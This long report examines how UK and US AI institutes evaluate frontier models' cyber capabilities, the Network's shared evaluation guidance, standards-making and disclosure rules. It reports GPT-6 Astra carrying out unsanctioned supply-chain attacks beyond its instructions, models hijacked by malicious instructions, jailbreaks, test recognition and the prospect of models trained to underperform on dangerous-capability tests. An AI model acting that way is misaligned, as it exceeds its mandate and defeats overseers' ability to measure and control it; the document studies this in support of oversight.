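The institutes jointly assessed a later Moonshot AI model, Kimi K3, and so avoided publishing conflicting figures for it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. On ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%. In UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

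The assessment gives one set of results under both institutes' names. It does not show whether each institute ran the tests separately or, if so, how closely their scores agreed. The institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, but 21.4% in US CAISI's own report earlier that month. The earlier score had a standard error of 0.9 points. If the later score had a similar error, chance alone could barely explain the difference. The institutes gave no other explanation.

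The comparison with American models is harder to follow because the text does not name them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives their average on ExploitBench as 76.2%. In US CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, the highest score on that benchmark was 57.2%, by Claude Mythos Preview. The institutes may have used newer models or different settings for the joint assessment, but a reader comparing the two documents could mistake the higher score for progress by the same models.

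### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI and US CAISI have both published cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. AISI later tested GPT-5.5 on 95 short tasks and found it among the strongest models it had seen. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

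US CAISI included both models as comparisons in its report on GLM-5.2:

| American test | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 65.6% | 70.5% |

GPT-5.5's lead on the capture-the-flag tasks is small enough that it could be due to chance, but Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is too large for that. These results broadly fit UK AISI's finding that Mythos Preview made its larger gains on longer attacks. But a model could be much better at one kind of test than the other, because ExploitBench measures how far it can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, while UK AISI's simulations require it to move through a whole network.

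The American report gives the budget, the scaffold and the state of the safeguards for Mythos Preview, but not which version US CAISI tested. UK AISI tested two versions, and only the newer one completed both simulated attacks. If US CAISI tested the older version, its scores may understate what the newer one could do.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to compare because they measure different things. UK AISI studied its behaviour and found that it carried out more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models. The ARC-AGI-3 scores that ARC Prize and OpenAI have discussed measure how well it solves unfamiliar puzzles, so they neither support nor contradict UK AISI's finding. To check that finding, another body would have to give Astra similar opportunities to attack targets outside its instructions and count how often it did so. It would also need the exact instructions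 UK AISI used, since a model may be more likely to attack a target that nobody has clearly told it to leave alone.

### Criticism of the American criteria

US CAISI's choice of what to measure has also drawn criticism. Its September 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates".

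Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that, in the tests, the most secure DeepSeek model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from its user's task. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers echoing the Chinese Communist Party's narratives as the American models did.

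In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who develops AI models, accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He presents his conclusions about NIST's motives as opinion, but he also points out that NIST's report contains no evidence of malicious code, back doors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. This matters to anyone who took "security risk" to mean that DeepSeek had planted something in its models. It doesn't answer the finding about malicious instructions, because a model can be easy for outsiders to hijack even if its developer had no bad intentions.

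The political criterion is more open to question. US CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and its answers in English with about 7%. This is useful to someone choosing a model to answer questions about China. But the measure can't detect bias towards any other government, and it provides little evidence of whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. Including it in a comparison of Chinese and American models makes the result partly a judgement about political content.

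US CAISI can reply that the government asked for this work. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluations of Chinese models' alignment with state narratives, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). According to MeriTalk, CAISI also cautioned that the September results were preliminary and that its measurements were "known to have methodological limitations". For the later DeepSeek test, it said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. That answers the charge that it picked them after seeing the scores, but doesn't address whether they favour American models.

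Later reports from US CAISI include results that favour Chinese models, which counts against the idea that its tests always produce the findings the US government wants. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack in CAISI's test, though its safeguards still allowed it to help with cyber-attacks. In September 2025 CAISI found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results, but by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

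The choice of reference model greatly affects claims about cost. US CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model with similar ability and a similar price per token. CAISI found DeepSeek between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. UK AISI compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5, the closed model that DeepSeek had matched on short cyber tasks. For tasks that both models solved reliably, UK AISI put the cost at $0.28 for DeepSeek and $12.50 for Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much.

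## What shared guidance and proposed standards settle, and what they leave open

The Network's 2026 guidance requires evaluators to make certain decisions deliberately, write them down and give reasons, but it leaves most of those decisions to each evaluator. UK AISI and US CAISI could therefore have followed all of the guidance and still published different estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What the members agreed in February

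The Network published a statement on evaluation methods on 13 February 2026, after its members met in San Diego. The AI Security Institute's account lists eight areas of consensus. The last column of this table shows what each evaluator still has to decide.

| Area of agreement | What evaluators should do | What they still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Settle what an evaluation is for before developing or running it, and state this in the report | Which objective to choose |
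| Transparency | Explain methods and choices so that others can replicate the results | What to do when the tasks are secret |
| Performance | Test the model at its best or in expected use, depending on the objective | How much effort to put into elicitation |
| Quality assurance | Look for faults, for example by analysing transcripts, even on a small budget | How many transcripts to read |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation, and its elicitation, on its own | What format to use |
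| Headline findings | Make them clear to non-specialists | How much technical detail to add |
| Validity | Estimate uncertainty and design tests with real conditions in mind | How much uncertainty is acceptable |
| Languages and cultures | Consider whether safeguards and performance vary between them | Which languages to test |

Some of these points would help a parliamentary committee as much as a scientist. For instance, an institute that reports each evaluation separately can't hide a worrying cyber result by averaging it with reassuring chemistry results.

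The members also left five questions open. They did not settle whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, what evaluators with limited resources should do first, or how to test whole AI systems and not only the models inside them. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be. The fifth was what information to share, since details that let others repeat a test may also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The members thought this was less of a problem for public benchmarks, so they agree most firmly on transparency for the tests that carry the least risk.

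According to the AI Security Institute, three institutes had published answers to three of these questions by July. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to ask first what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. It then recommends starting with light tests and going deeper if there is a warning sign. Singapore's institute explains how to test a complete system, including how to build a realistic environment and measure the route an agent took as well as the outcome. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for sensitive details. Each answer is one institute's view, and the other nine members are free to disagree.

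The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions no such paper on risk models or report templates. Risk models are the harder of the two questions. AISI chooses its tasks by asking how a capability could lead to harm, whereas an institute that starts from a public benchmark may measure something no attacker needs.

The American account of the February statement is more guarded than the British one. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and describes it as covering automated evaluations, while the British account applies it to AI evaluations in general. NIST also wrote that US CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it would continue to advocate for US interests. These aims are compatible with sound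 measurement, but they suggest that the United States might resist a common method it thought would disadvantage American companies.

### What the July guidance adds

*Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, turns part of the February statement into instructions. It is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not build) and assumes they will use existing tests. It covers automated evaluation, in which software marks the answers, often with an LLM judge.

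Evaluators should first define the construct they want to measure and state what they have left out. If it has several parts, they should measure each separately. They should then survey the available benchmarks, inspect the questions where they can, and reject tests too easy or too hard to distinguish between models. They should also consider whether a model may have seen the questions in training.

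The rules on comparability separate how answers are marked from how evaluators elicit them. Marking should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. This is a sensible answer to the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, where the choice of harness greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score. But the guidance defines comparability across models, versions or points in time. It does not require two evaluators to use the same grader, so each could mark consistently and still disagree with the other.

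To prevent evaluators from tuning their methods to the questions they will report on, the Network recommends splitting the test into three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for adjusting prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20–30%, which evaluators should not look at until they have finished tuning.

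Scoring a model only on items that weren't used for tuning removes one source of false confidence, but it makes the final score less precise. Keeping 20% to 30% of items for the final score would leave only 120 to 180 questions from a benchmark of 600, and 8 to 12 tasks from a set of 40. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that evaluators with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller share.

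The split can also make two institutes' scores less comparable. Under the guidance, each evaluator should make and document its own split if a benchmark doesn't come with one. Suppose two institutes each draw 150 questions at random from the same 600, and a model reliably answers exactly half of the 600 correctly. In 95 out of 100 such comparisons, the gap between their scores would be anywhere from zero to nearly ten percentage points, even with identical prompts and perfect marking. Agreeing on one split would remove that gap, but the guidance doesn't call for it.

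Evaluators have to document, and sometimes justify, their choices for most settings, including the temperature, the reasoning effort, the company serving the model, the state of the safeguards and the method of combining repeated attempts. They should also record each change they make during elicitation and its effect on the results. If two institutes had permission to read each other's records, they could trace many of the discrepancies that the joint exercises found, though the discrepancies would remain.

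The instructions on logs are stricter. Evaluators should keep every input, output and interaction with the test environment, along with the judge's log. They should record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code. They should also label each run so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final result. An auditor with access to such a log could check whether an institute had run the test five times and reported only the best score. However, the guidance doesn't require evaluators to publish the logs or show them to anyone.

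Evaluators who use an LLM judge should compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. They may also use several judges or prediction-powered inference. This technique estimates the judge's average error from a small human-marked sample and corrects the overall score for it. The guidance sets no maximum acceptable rate of disagreement. In the joint exercises, judges and people disagreed on about 5% to 41% of cases, depending on the language and the task.

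Some of the practical checks are weaker than they look. An outside company may serve a degraded copy of a model, so evaluators should use the exploratory set to check that their results roughly match the developer's. With five questions, this will catch only serious faults. An undegraded model that answers 80% of questions correctly would still get three or fewer of the five right about a quarter of the time. Using the developer's scores as the reference also makes the test slightly less independent, although an evaluator who investigates a discrepancy may find that the developer was wrong.

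Evaluators should also disclose any sign in a model's output that it recognised the test, and discuss what this means for the result. The Network treats measuring unstated recognition as an open research problem.

### The tests that the guidance leaves out

The guidance excludes much of what makes government evaluations different from ordinary benchmarking. It does not cover red teaming and other safeguard tests, agentic evaluations, expert capability assessments, propensity evaluations (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), human uplift studies or the emerging field of open-world evaluations. It also does not cover how to design new tests or interpret results.

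UK AISI's best-known findings of 2026 mostly fall into those categories. Its simulated network attacks are agentic evaluations, and its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks concerns propensity. Of the tests described so far, Scale AI's chemistry questions fit the guidance much better, because they are a fixed set that tests a capability. The Network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. But evaluators of agents must also choose tools, a scaffold and a secure environment, and the Network refers readers elsewhere for guidance on those choices.

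The Network had reasons to start with automated tests. New third-party evaluators will probably run these first, and members could agree on them more easily than on methods for secret weapons tests. The Network also recommends combining them with other kinds of test. But readers may take compliance with "Network best practice" to mean more than it does. An evaluator could follow every instruction for a multiple-choice biology test without learning whether the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

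Leaving out interpretation matters at least as much for governments, because the members have not agreed on capability thresholds or how to set them.

The Network has said its next documents will pay particular attention to agentic capabilities. In November 2026, the American centre opened a consultation on a draft guide to evaluating uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The consultation runs until 22 February 2027, so any final American guidance on uplift will come after that, and the Network's other members would then have to decide whether to adopt it.

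### The American draft and the European code

The Network based its guidance largely on NIST AI 800-2, which US CAISI released as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the February statement. CAISI took comments until the end of March, and the Network's July guidance still cites that draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and come partly from CAISI's work with American developers.

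| | NIST AI 800-2 | Network guidance | EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Public draft, January 2026 | Completed July 2026 | Commitments for developers who sign the Code |
| Main users | Technical staff at deployers, developers and outside evaluators | Third-party evaluators | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Subject | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Automated tests, mostly of capabilities | Evaluations of systemic risk |
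| Treatment of results | A separate part on analysis and reporting | Keep full logs; interpretation excluded | Show that results are valid and reproducible |

The two sets of practices give similar advice on choosing and running tests, but differ more on what happens afterwards. Princeton University researchers describe the third part of the American draft, on analysing and reporting results, in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators should consider reporting results for each question as well as averages. Those results would let another institute work out whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different ones on each run, which an average can't show. Evaluators should also qualify their claims, and the draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

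The Princeton researchers support the draft but object that it concentrates on accuracy. Their evidence is the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, in which reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They want NIST to treat four properties as standard objectives of evaluation:

- Consistency, or whether the system behaves the same way when conditions stay the same.
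- Robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults.
- Predictability, or whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- Safety, or how much harm its failures cause.

They also object that the draft treats the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and certainty, when in their view several attempts should be a basic requirement. The researchers are recommending their own framework, so they can be expected to favour it, and they call their findings preliminary. Their proposal also suits some government tests better than others, because a company that lets an agent issue refunds needs consistency, while a hacker may need only one success.

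Civil rights and civil society groups also commented on the draft. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it.

Both the American draft and the Network's guidance require evaluators to report uncertainty, but evaluators can calculate it in several ways. NIST AI 800-3, a separate report published in February 2026, recommends generalised linear mixed models, which are equations that estimate an AI model's ability while allowing some questions to be harder than others. When NIST tried this approach on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A shared formula would help institutes compare their margins of error, but it could not correct for a weak prompt or a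 faulty task because the calculation starts from the scores the test produced.

The European requirements are shorter and carry more force. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is sound within the test itself, rather than caused by faulty tasks or marking errors. External validity means the result also holds in real conditions. Reproducibility means someone else can obtain the result again with the same materials and method.

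These requirements concern the quality of an evaluation and leave the choice of tasks to the developer, so two developers could meet them with quite different cyber tests. Reproducibility in this sense is also easier to achieve than agreement between independently built tests. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes could each have rerun their own data-leakage test and got much the same score, yet the two tests gave different results for how safe each model was.

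The Code still gives the AI Office an advantage over the Network, because developers that sign it have a duty to answer the office. If a signatory presents an evaluation with no evidence of external validity, the office can ask for that evidence and can use its powers under the AI Act if the reply is inadequate. Nobody has a comparable power over an evaluator who ignores the Network's guidance, and the Code's requirements apply to developers, not to the institutes' own tests.

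### How a formal standard is made

A formal standard involves more parties than any of these documents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. A member proposes a project and the others vote on whether to start it. Experts then write a working draft, the committee comments on it and revises it, and the national bodies vote on a draft international standard. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

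The committee's ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems, with one part giving an overview and another covering red teaming. It applies to AI systems in general, so it would not by itself settle how many tokens a frontier model should be allowed to use in a hacking test.

In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI. In 2023, the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025, a deadline they missed. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. This makes European standards matter more than most and gives companies a strong reason to influence them. The Commission's request covers high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the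 Code of Practice is the main way to show compliance until a suitable standard exists.

NIST has tried to shorten the standards process with "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with public comments and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. One covers public documents about AI models and datasets. NIST published an outline in September 2025 and a full draft ten months later, in July 2026, but even the full draft is only a preliminary text.

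These timescales are long compared with the pace of testing. A committee that began a three-year project when the first state institute opened in November 2023 would have finished in November 2026. In that time, models went from failing most apprentice-level cyber tasks to completing simulated attacks on whole networks.

### Templates, accreditation and mutual recognition

Report templates are the most developed proposals for a shared system. *EvalCards* (2025), a paper by language-technology researchers, proposes a standard format for reporting evaluations and compares the present situation with chemistry before the Karlsruhe Congress of 1860, when chemists lacked common standards. The comparison is apt in one respect, since chemists then wrote the same compound in several ways and needed a common notation to tell which of their disagreements were real. A shared template could help the institutes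 do this too.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a zero draft meant for documents that anyone can read. NIST's earlier *Extended Outline* (2025) had left open how to fit descriptions of testing into the templates, and whether each item should be required, recommended or suggested. That choice affects accountability because an institute can leave out a suggested item, such as the token budget, without explanation, whereas it has to fill in a required item or give a reason that readers can question.

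A template strict enough to make results comparable may not fit every test. A token budget makes sense for an agent but not for a laboratory study of 40 people. One solution would be a short compulsory section for all evaluations, with separate pages for each kind of test. The compulsory section could include the model version, the access the evaluator had, the state of the safeguards, the number of attempts and the rule for counting success. Most of the unexplained differences between the British and American results for the same models involve one of these items or the scaffold.

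Accreditation would go further, because an outside body would check the evaluator as well as its reports. Laboratories in other industries are already accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. To qualify, a laboratory must show that its staff are competent, its equipment works and its methods are suitable. NIST runs one such programme in the United States. Accreditation bodies in different countries also recognise one another's decisions, which lets a manufacturer test a product once and sell it in several markets.

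Laboratories in such schemes often take proficiency tests, in which they all measure the same sample and compare the results. The Network's joint exercises were a rough version of this, although their purpose was to improve methods and nobody could fail. A real proficiency test for AI evaluators could give each evaluator the same open-weight model and a secret set of tasks, then check whether their scores fell within an agreed margin. Evaluators would have to retake it often, since one who could get the best performance from a 2024 model may not manage it with a later one.

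Neither the February statement nor the July guidance creates an accreditation scheme or commits any government to accept another's results. Accreditation could show a government considering mutual recognition that an evaluator follows its method competently, but not that the method measures the right thing.

Governments could avoid some of these problems by having one body run a common test. NIST began something similar in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outside groups submit datasets, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models on data that the developers can't see. Every model gets the same questions, metrics and scoring. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety rather than dangerous capabilities. Participation is voluntary. NIST also warned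 against reading too much into early results from so few datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A central test makes scores comparable by removing the differences between laboratories. But other governments would have to trust NIST to run it properly and to keep testing their companies' models if relations with Washington worsened. The export restrictions of June 2026 make that a real concern.

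### The case against standardising too early

The main objection to common standards is that evaluators still don't know which tests are good. Zhu and colleagues found flaws in most of the agent benchmarks they examined. If a standards body had adopted the airline section of τ-bench, it would have rewarded developers for building agents that did nothing on some tasks. Correcting the standard would have required another round of drafts and votes.

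A fixed test also gives developers a target to train for, so scores can rise without a matching gain in skill. On a test of dangerous capabilities, developers may instead have an incentive to score low, and could train a model to do badly on the official tasks while it remains dangerous on slightly different ones. Keeping the questions secret reduces both risks but does not remove them, because developers would still know the format and the subject.

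Standards can also narrow what evaluators look for. The Network warns that automation tends to favour skills that software can mark easily over the ones evaluators care about. FedScoop reports that in Scale AI's chemistry test, models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway, which surprised the researcher who led the work. A standard that required only an accuracy score would have left this finding out.

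Numerical rules become outdated especially quickly. A standard based on the one-million-token finding from the third joint exercise would already be outdated, but institutes using it would believe they were following good practice.

Governments can standardise reporting and process before they standardise the tests. An institute can state its token budget even if the right budget is not yet settled, and on any benchmark it can keep the questions it uses for tuning separate from those it uses for final testing. Another NIST draft takes this approach to the design of evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments that suit their own objectives, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The Network's guidance recommends version numbers for evaluations, so that readers can trace each result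 to the version that produced it even after the test changes.

This reply is partly persuasive. The pilot teams resolved most of their disagreement over school maths problems by comparing code and settings, without any prior standard for the test. But good reporting explains why two scores differ without removing the difference. A minister who wants to act when models reach a certain level of skill needs a measurement that stays the same long enough to define that level. If every institute designs and documents its own test, the minister will have no common scale, even if each test is well run.

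Institutes could therefore standardise some tests and leave others to each institute's judgement. For a joint comparison, they could agree on one set of tasks, one split, one judge and one budget, use them for a limited period, and replace them on a set date. Each institute could also test the same model in whatever way it thought would reveal the most danger, which would help to catch what the common test missed. This would mean two rounds of testing on each model, which is hard to fit into the few days that evaluators sometimes get before a release.

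Even a complete, standardised report does little for public accountability if only the developer and a few officials see it. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute proposes disclosure principles for evaluators of all kinds, but each government still decides what its own institute may release.

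## What governments may publish, and what they have published

An evaluation report can contain anything from a model's name and headline score to the exact prompts that produced a dangerous answer. A government may have good reason to withhold the prompts but not the score. Governments have five main reasons for confidentiality, and each justifies withholding a different part of the report for a different length of time.

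### Five reasons to withhold information

Secrecy is easiest to defend when the details are hazardous. If an evaluator finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, publishing the prompt and the answer could help someone do it. The AI Security Institute withheld its methods for high-risk tasks from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* for this reason, but still published success rates. These are usually of little use to an attacker, though Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked results could point malicious actors towards research they would not otherwise have tried. How long the secrecy should last depends on the hazard. A jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) loses most of its danger once the developer has blocked it, but a working laboratory method can stay dangerous for decades.

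Trade secrets cover what the developer tells the institute about how the model works, what its internal tests found, and when it will go on sale. The release date is secret only until release, but a training method may keep its value for years. The model's score can reveal a trade secret before release, because a rival would learn how good the next product is, but it seldom does afterwards.

An institute also needs to keep its test questions and marking scheme out of developers' hands and out of models' training data. In May 2024, AISI (2024) used 95 public capture-the-flag tasks and wrote ten private ones as a check. The models did about as well on the private tasks, which suggested they had not simply memorised the public ones. An institute can publish its private tasks once it stops using them, unless they are also hazardous.

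A more awkward reason for withholding results is that access is voluntary. A developer that dislikes a published result can refuse to provide its next model, so an institute may withhold the result, the developer's name or even the fact that it ran a test. Thurnherr makes a similar point about sharing between institutes. A company with no legal duty to provide information may stop doing so if an institute shares it too widely. The risk persists because the institute will always want the next model. It also gives the institute a motive to withhold harmless information that the public would want, such as which company's safeguards are weakest.

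Governments withhold intelligence about attackers, details of weaknesses in a country's defences and sometimes the test itself to protect national security. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations on these subjects, because they require very sensitive knowledge. This kind of secrecy can last for decades, and it is the hardest for outsiders to challenge because the evidence that would justify it is also secret.

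An institute often has more than one reason for withholding parts of a report. If it cites only "sensitivities", readers can't tell which parts it could publish now, which it could publish after release, and which it should never publish.

### What the law allows in Europe and Britain

Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on those who apply the Act. The interests they should protect are listed in Recital 167, an explanatory passage of the Act, and include intellectual property and trade secrets, effective enforcement, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The list does not include developers' willingness to cooperate. The AI Office has less need to protect that willingness than UK AISI does, because the AI Office can compel access.

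A commentary in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators have to show that disclosure is strictly necessary, while a company can often block access just by claiming a trade secret. The argument is mainly about what regulators can obtain, but it matters to the public too, since the AI Office can't publish information it never receives. The commentary appeared a year before the office gained its enforcement powers, so its claim about how companies will behave is a prediction.

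People can also ask for the Commission's documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release. It must release any parts of a document that no exception covers. The exceptions normally last up to 30 years, but can last longer for commercial interests and the most sensitive documents. An applicant who asks the Commission to reconsider and is still unsuccessful can go to the European Ombudsman or to court.

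For some investigations, such as competition cases, EU courts let the Commission presume that the law protects the whole file from disclosure. If they extended this presumption to the AI Office's evaluations, an applicant would have to overcome it before getting even part of a report.

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) answers freedom-of-information requests about UK AISI, which is part of the department. Several exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000 could cover an evaluation:

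- Section 24 covers information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests.
- Section 41 covers information that someone else gave the government in confidence.
- Section 22A covers unfinished research that is due for publication, if early release would cause certain kinds of harm.

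Sections 22A, 24 and 43 require the department to weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. The Act sets no such test for section 41, but that section covers only information the government obtained from someone else. It therefore fits a developer's technical briefing better than a score UK AISI produced itself. An agreement with a developer cannot override the Act, although a promise of confidentiality makes section 41 easier to invoke.

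Two cases give some idea of how DSIT handles requests. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) concerned the guest list and budget for a conference that the AI Safety Institute was planning in San Francisco. The department replied within a week and released part of the information. The second case reached the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which decides complaints about refusals. According to the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), DSIT had used section 24 to refuse information about the 2024 general election, then released some of it during the investigation. The commissioner did not uphold the complaint, though the applicant had by then received more than DSIT first gave. Neither request concerned a model evaluation, so the cases do not show how the commissioner would weigh the public interest in disclosing one.

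### American research agreements

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) also has exemptions that could cover evaluations. Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information protected by another law. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Exemption 5 covers internal advice and drafts, but its protection for deliberations ends once a record is 25 years old. Since 2016, to withhold a record, agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, unless the law prohibits release.

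Exemption 4, like section 41 in Britain, generally does not cover information that the government creates. American law partly fills this gap with the cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. It lets the laboratory keep commercially valuable results of the joint research confidential for up to five years, even if its own staff produced them. If a developer's agreement with US CAISI is of this kind, a test score could stay confidential long after the model goes on sale, or even until the developer has replaced it.

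The law on cooperative research lets the government choose whether to publish results that its own staff produce, so it could publish a score while protecting the developer's documents. A lawsuit filed in 2026 may show how FOIA applies to American AI testing.

### Laws that make developers publish

Recent legislation puts more of the duty to publish on developers than on governments. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a transparency report. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow,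 and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries, and reports of serious safety incidents, are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report that combines and anonymises the details of the incidents. The public will get no equivalent report on the internal risk summaries.

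The EU's Code of Practice similarly separates what developers report from what they publish. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a full report on each model with systemic risk. They publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out commercially sensitive material or details that would weaken their safeguards.

These rules can make government findings public indirectly, since a developer may describe an institute's test in its own report. But the developer chooses the wording and how much of the result to include. California also requires companies to explain what they have removed, while UK AISI and US CAISI have no comparable duty for their own reports.

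### From colour names to model names

UK AISI's founding document promised "publicly accountable" evaluations. Its first major results, in May 2024, covered five models already in public use. The institute called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and sent the detailed findings for each model to its developer. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers did not know the models' names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

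Because the colours stayed the same throughout, readers could build a profile of each model. Green completed less than 10% of the short agent tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20–40%. Green also complied with up to 28% of one set of harmful questions even when no one tried to get past its safeguards. A company choosing a chatbot would have wanted to know which model Green was. The institute gave no reason for withholding the name, but protecting its relationship with the developer seems a more likely reason than keeping back hazardous detail, since it published the weakness itself.

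The institute named the models later that year, when it and its American counterpart published their reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged in December 2025 that the institute had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. By then it had tested more than 30 models.

The Trends Report gave the public much more information, but it combined results and did not name models or companies. It states that the institute's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a biological-misuse jailbreak in one leading system as in another released six months earlier, but identifies the two only as Model A and Model B. *5 key findings* adds that safeguards can vary hugely in strength between providers, without naming the strong or weak ones. These findings can help a legislator decide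 whether to set minimum standards, but they don't tell a hospital which model to buy.

The institute said it aimed to illustrate trends, not to compare models or developers. Combining the results suits that aim, and the report gives its margins of error and the number of repeated attempts. But a researcher who wanted to check a point on a chart could not be sure which version of the model to test. The charts show when each model was first released, but the institute tested later versions of some older models.

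In 2026 the institute began to name more models in its reports, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without these reports, British and American results could not be compared, but the institute still decides which findings appear in them. Some of its other findings have been published only in developers' system cards, such as the vulnerabilities that Transformer found listed there.

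### What the government will confirm

Ministers have been inconsistent about whether they will confirm that a test is taking place. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied, according to Hansard, that the government does not give "a running commentary" on this, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Yet in June another minister told the House of Lords about the tests of Mythos and Fable. In October Narayan himself announced that UK AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express, though he did not name all the models under test.

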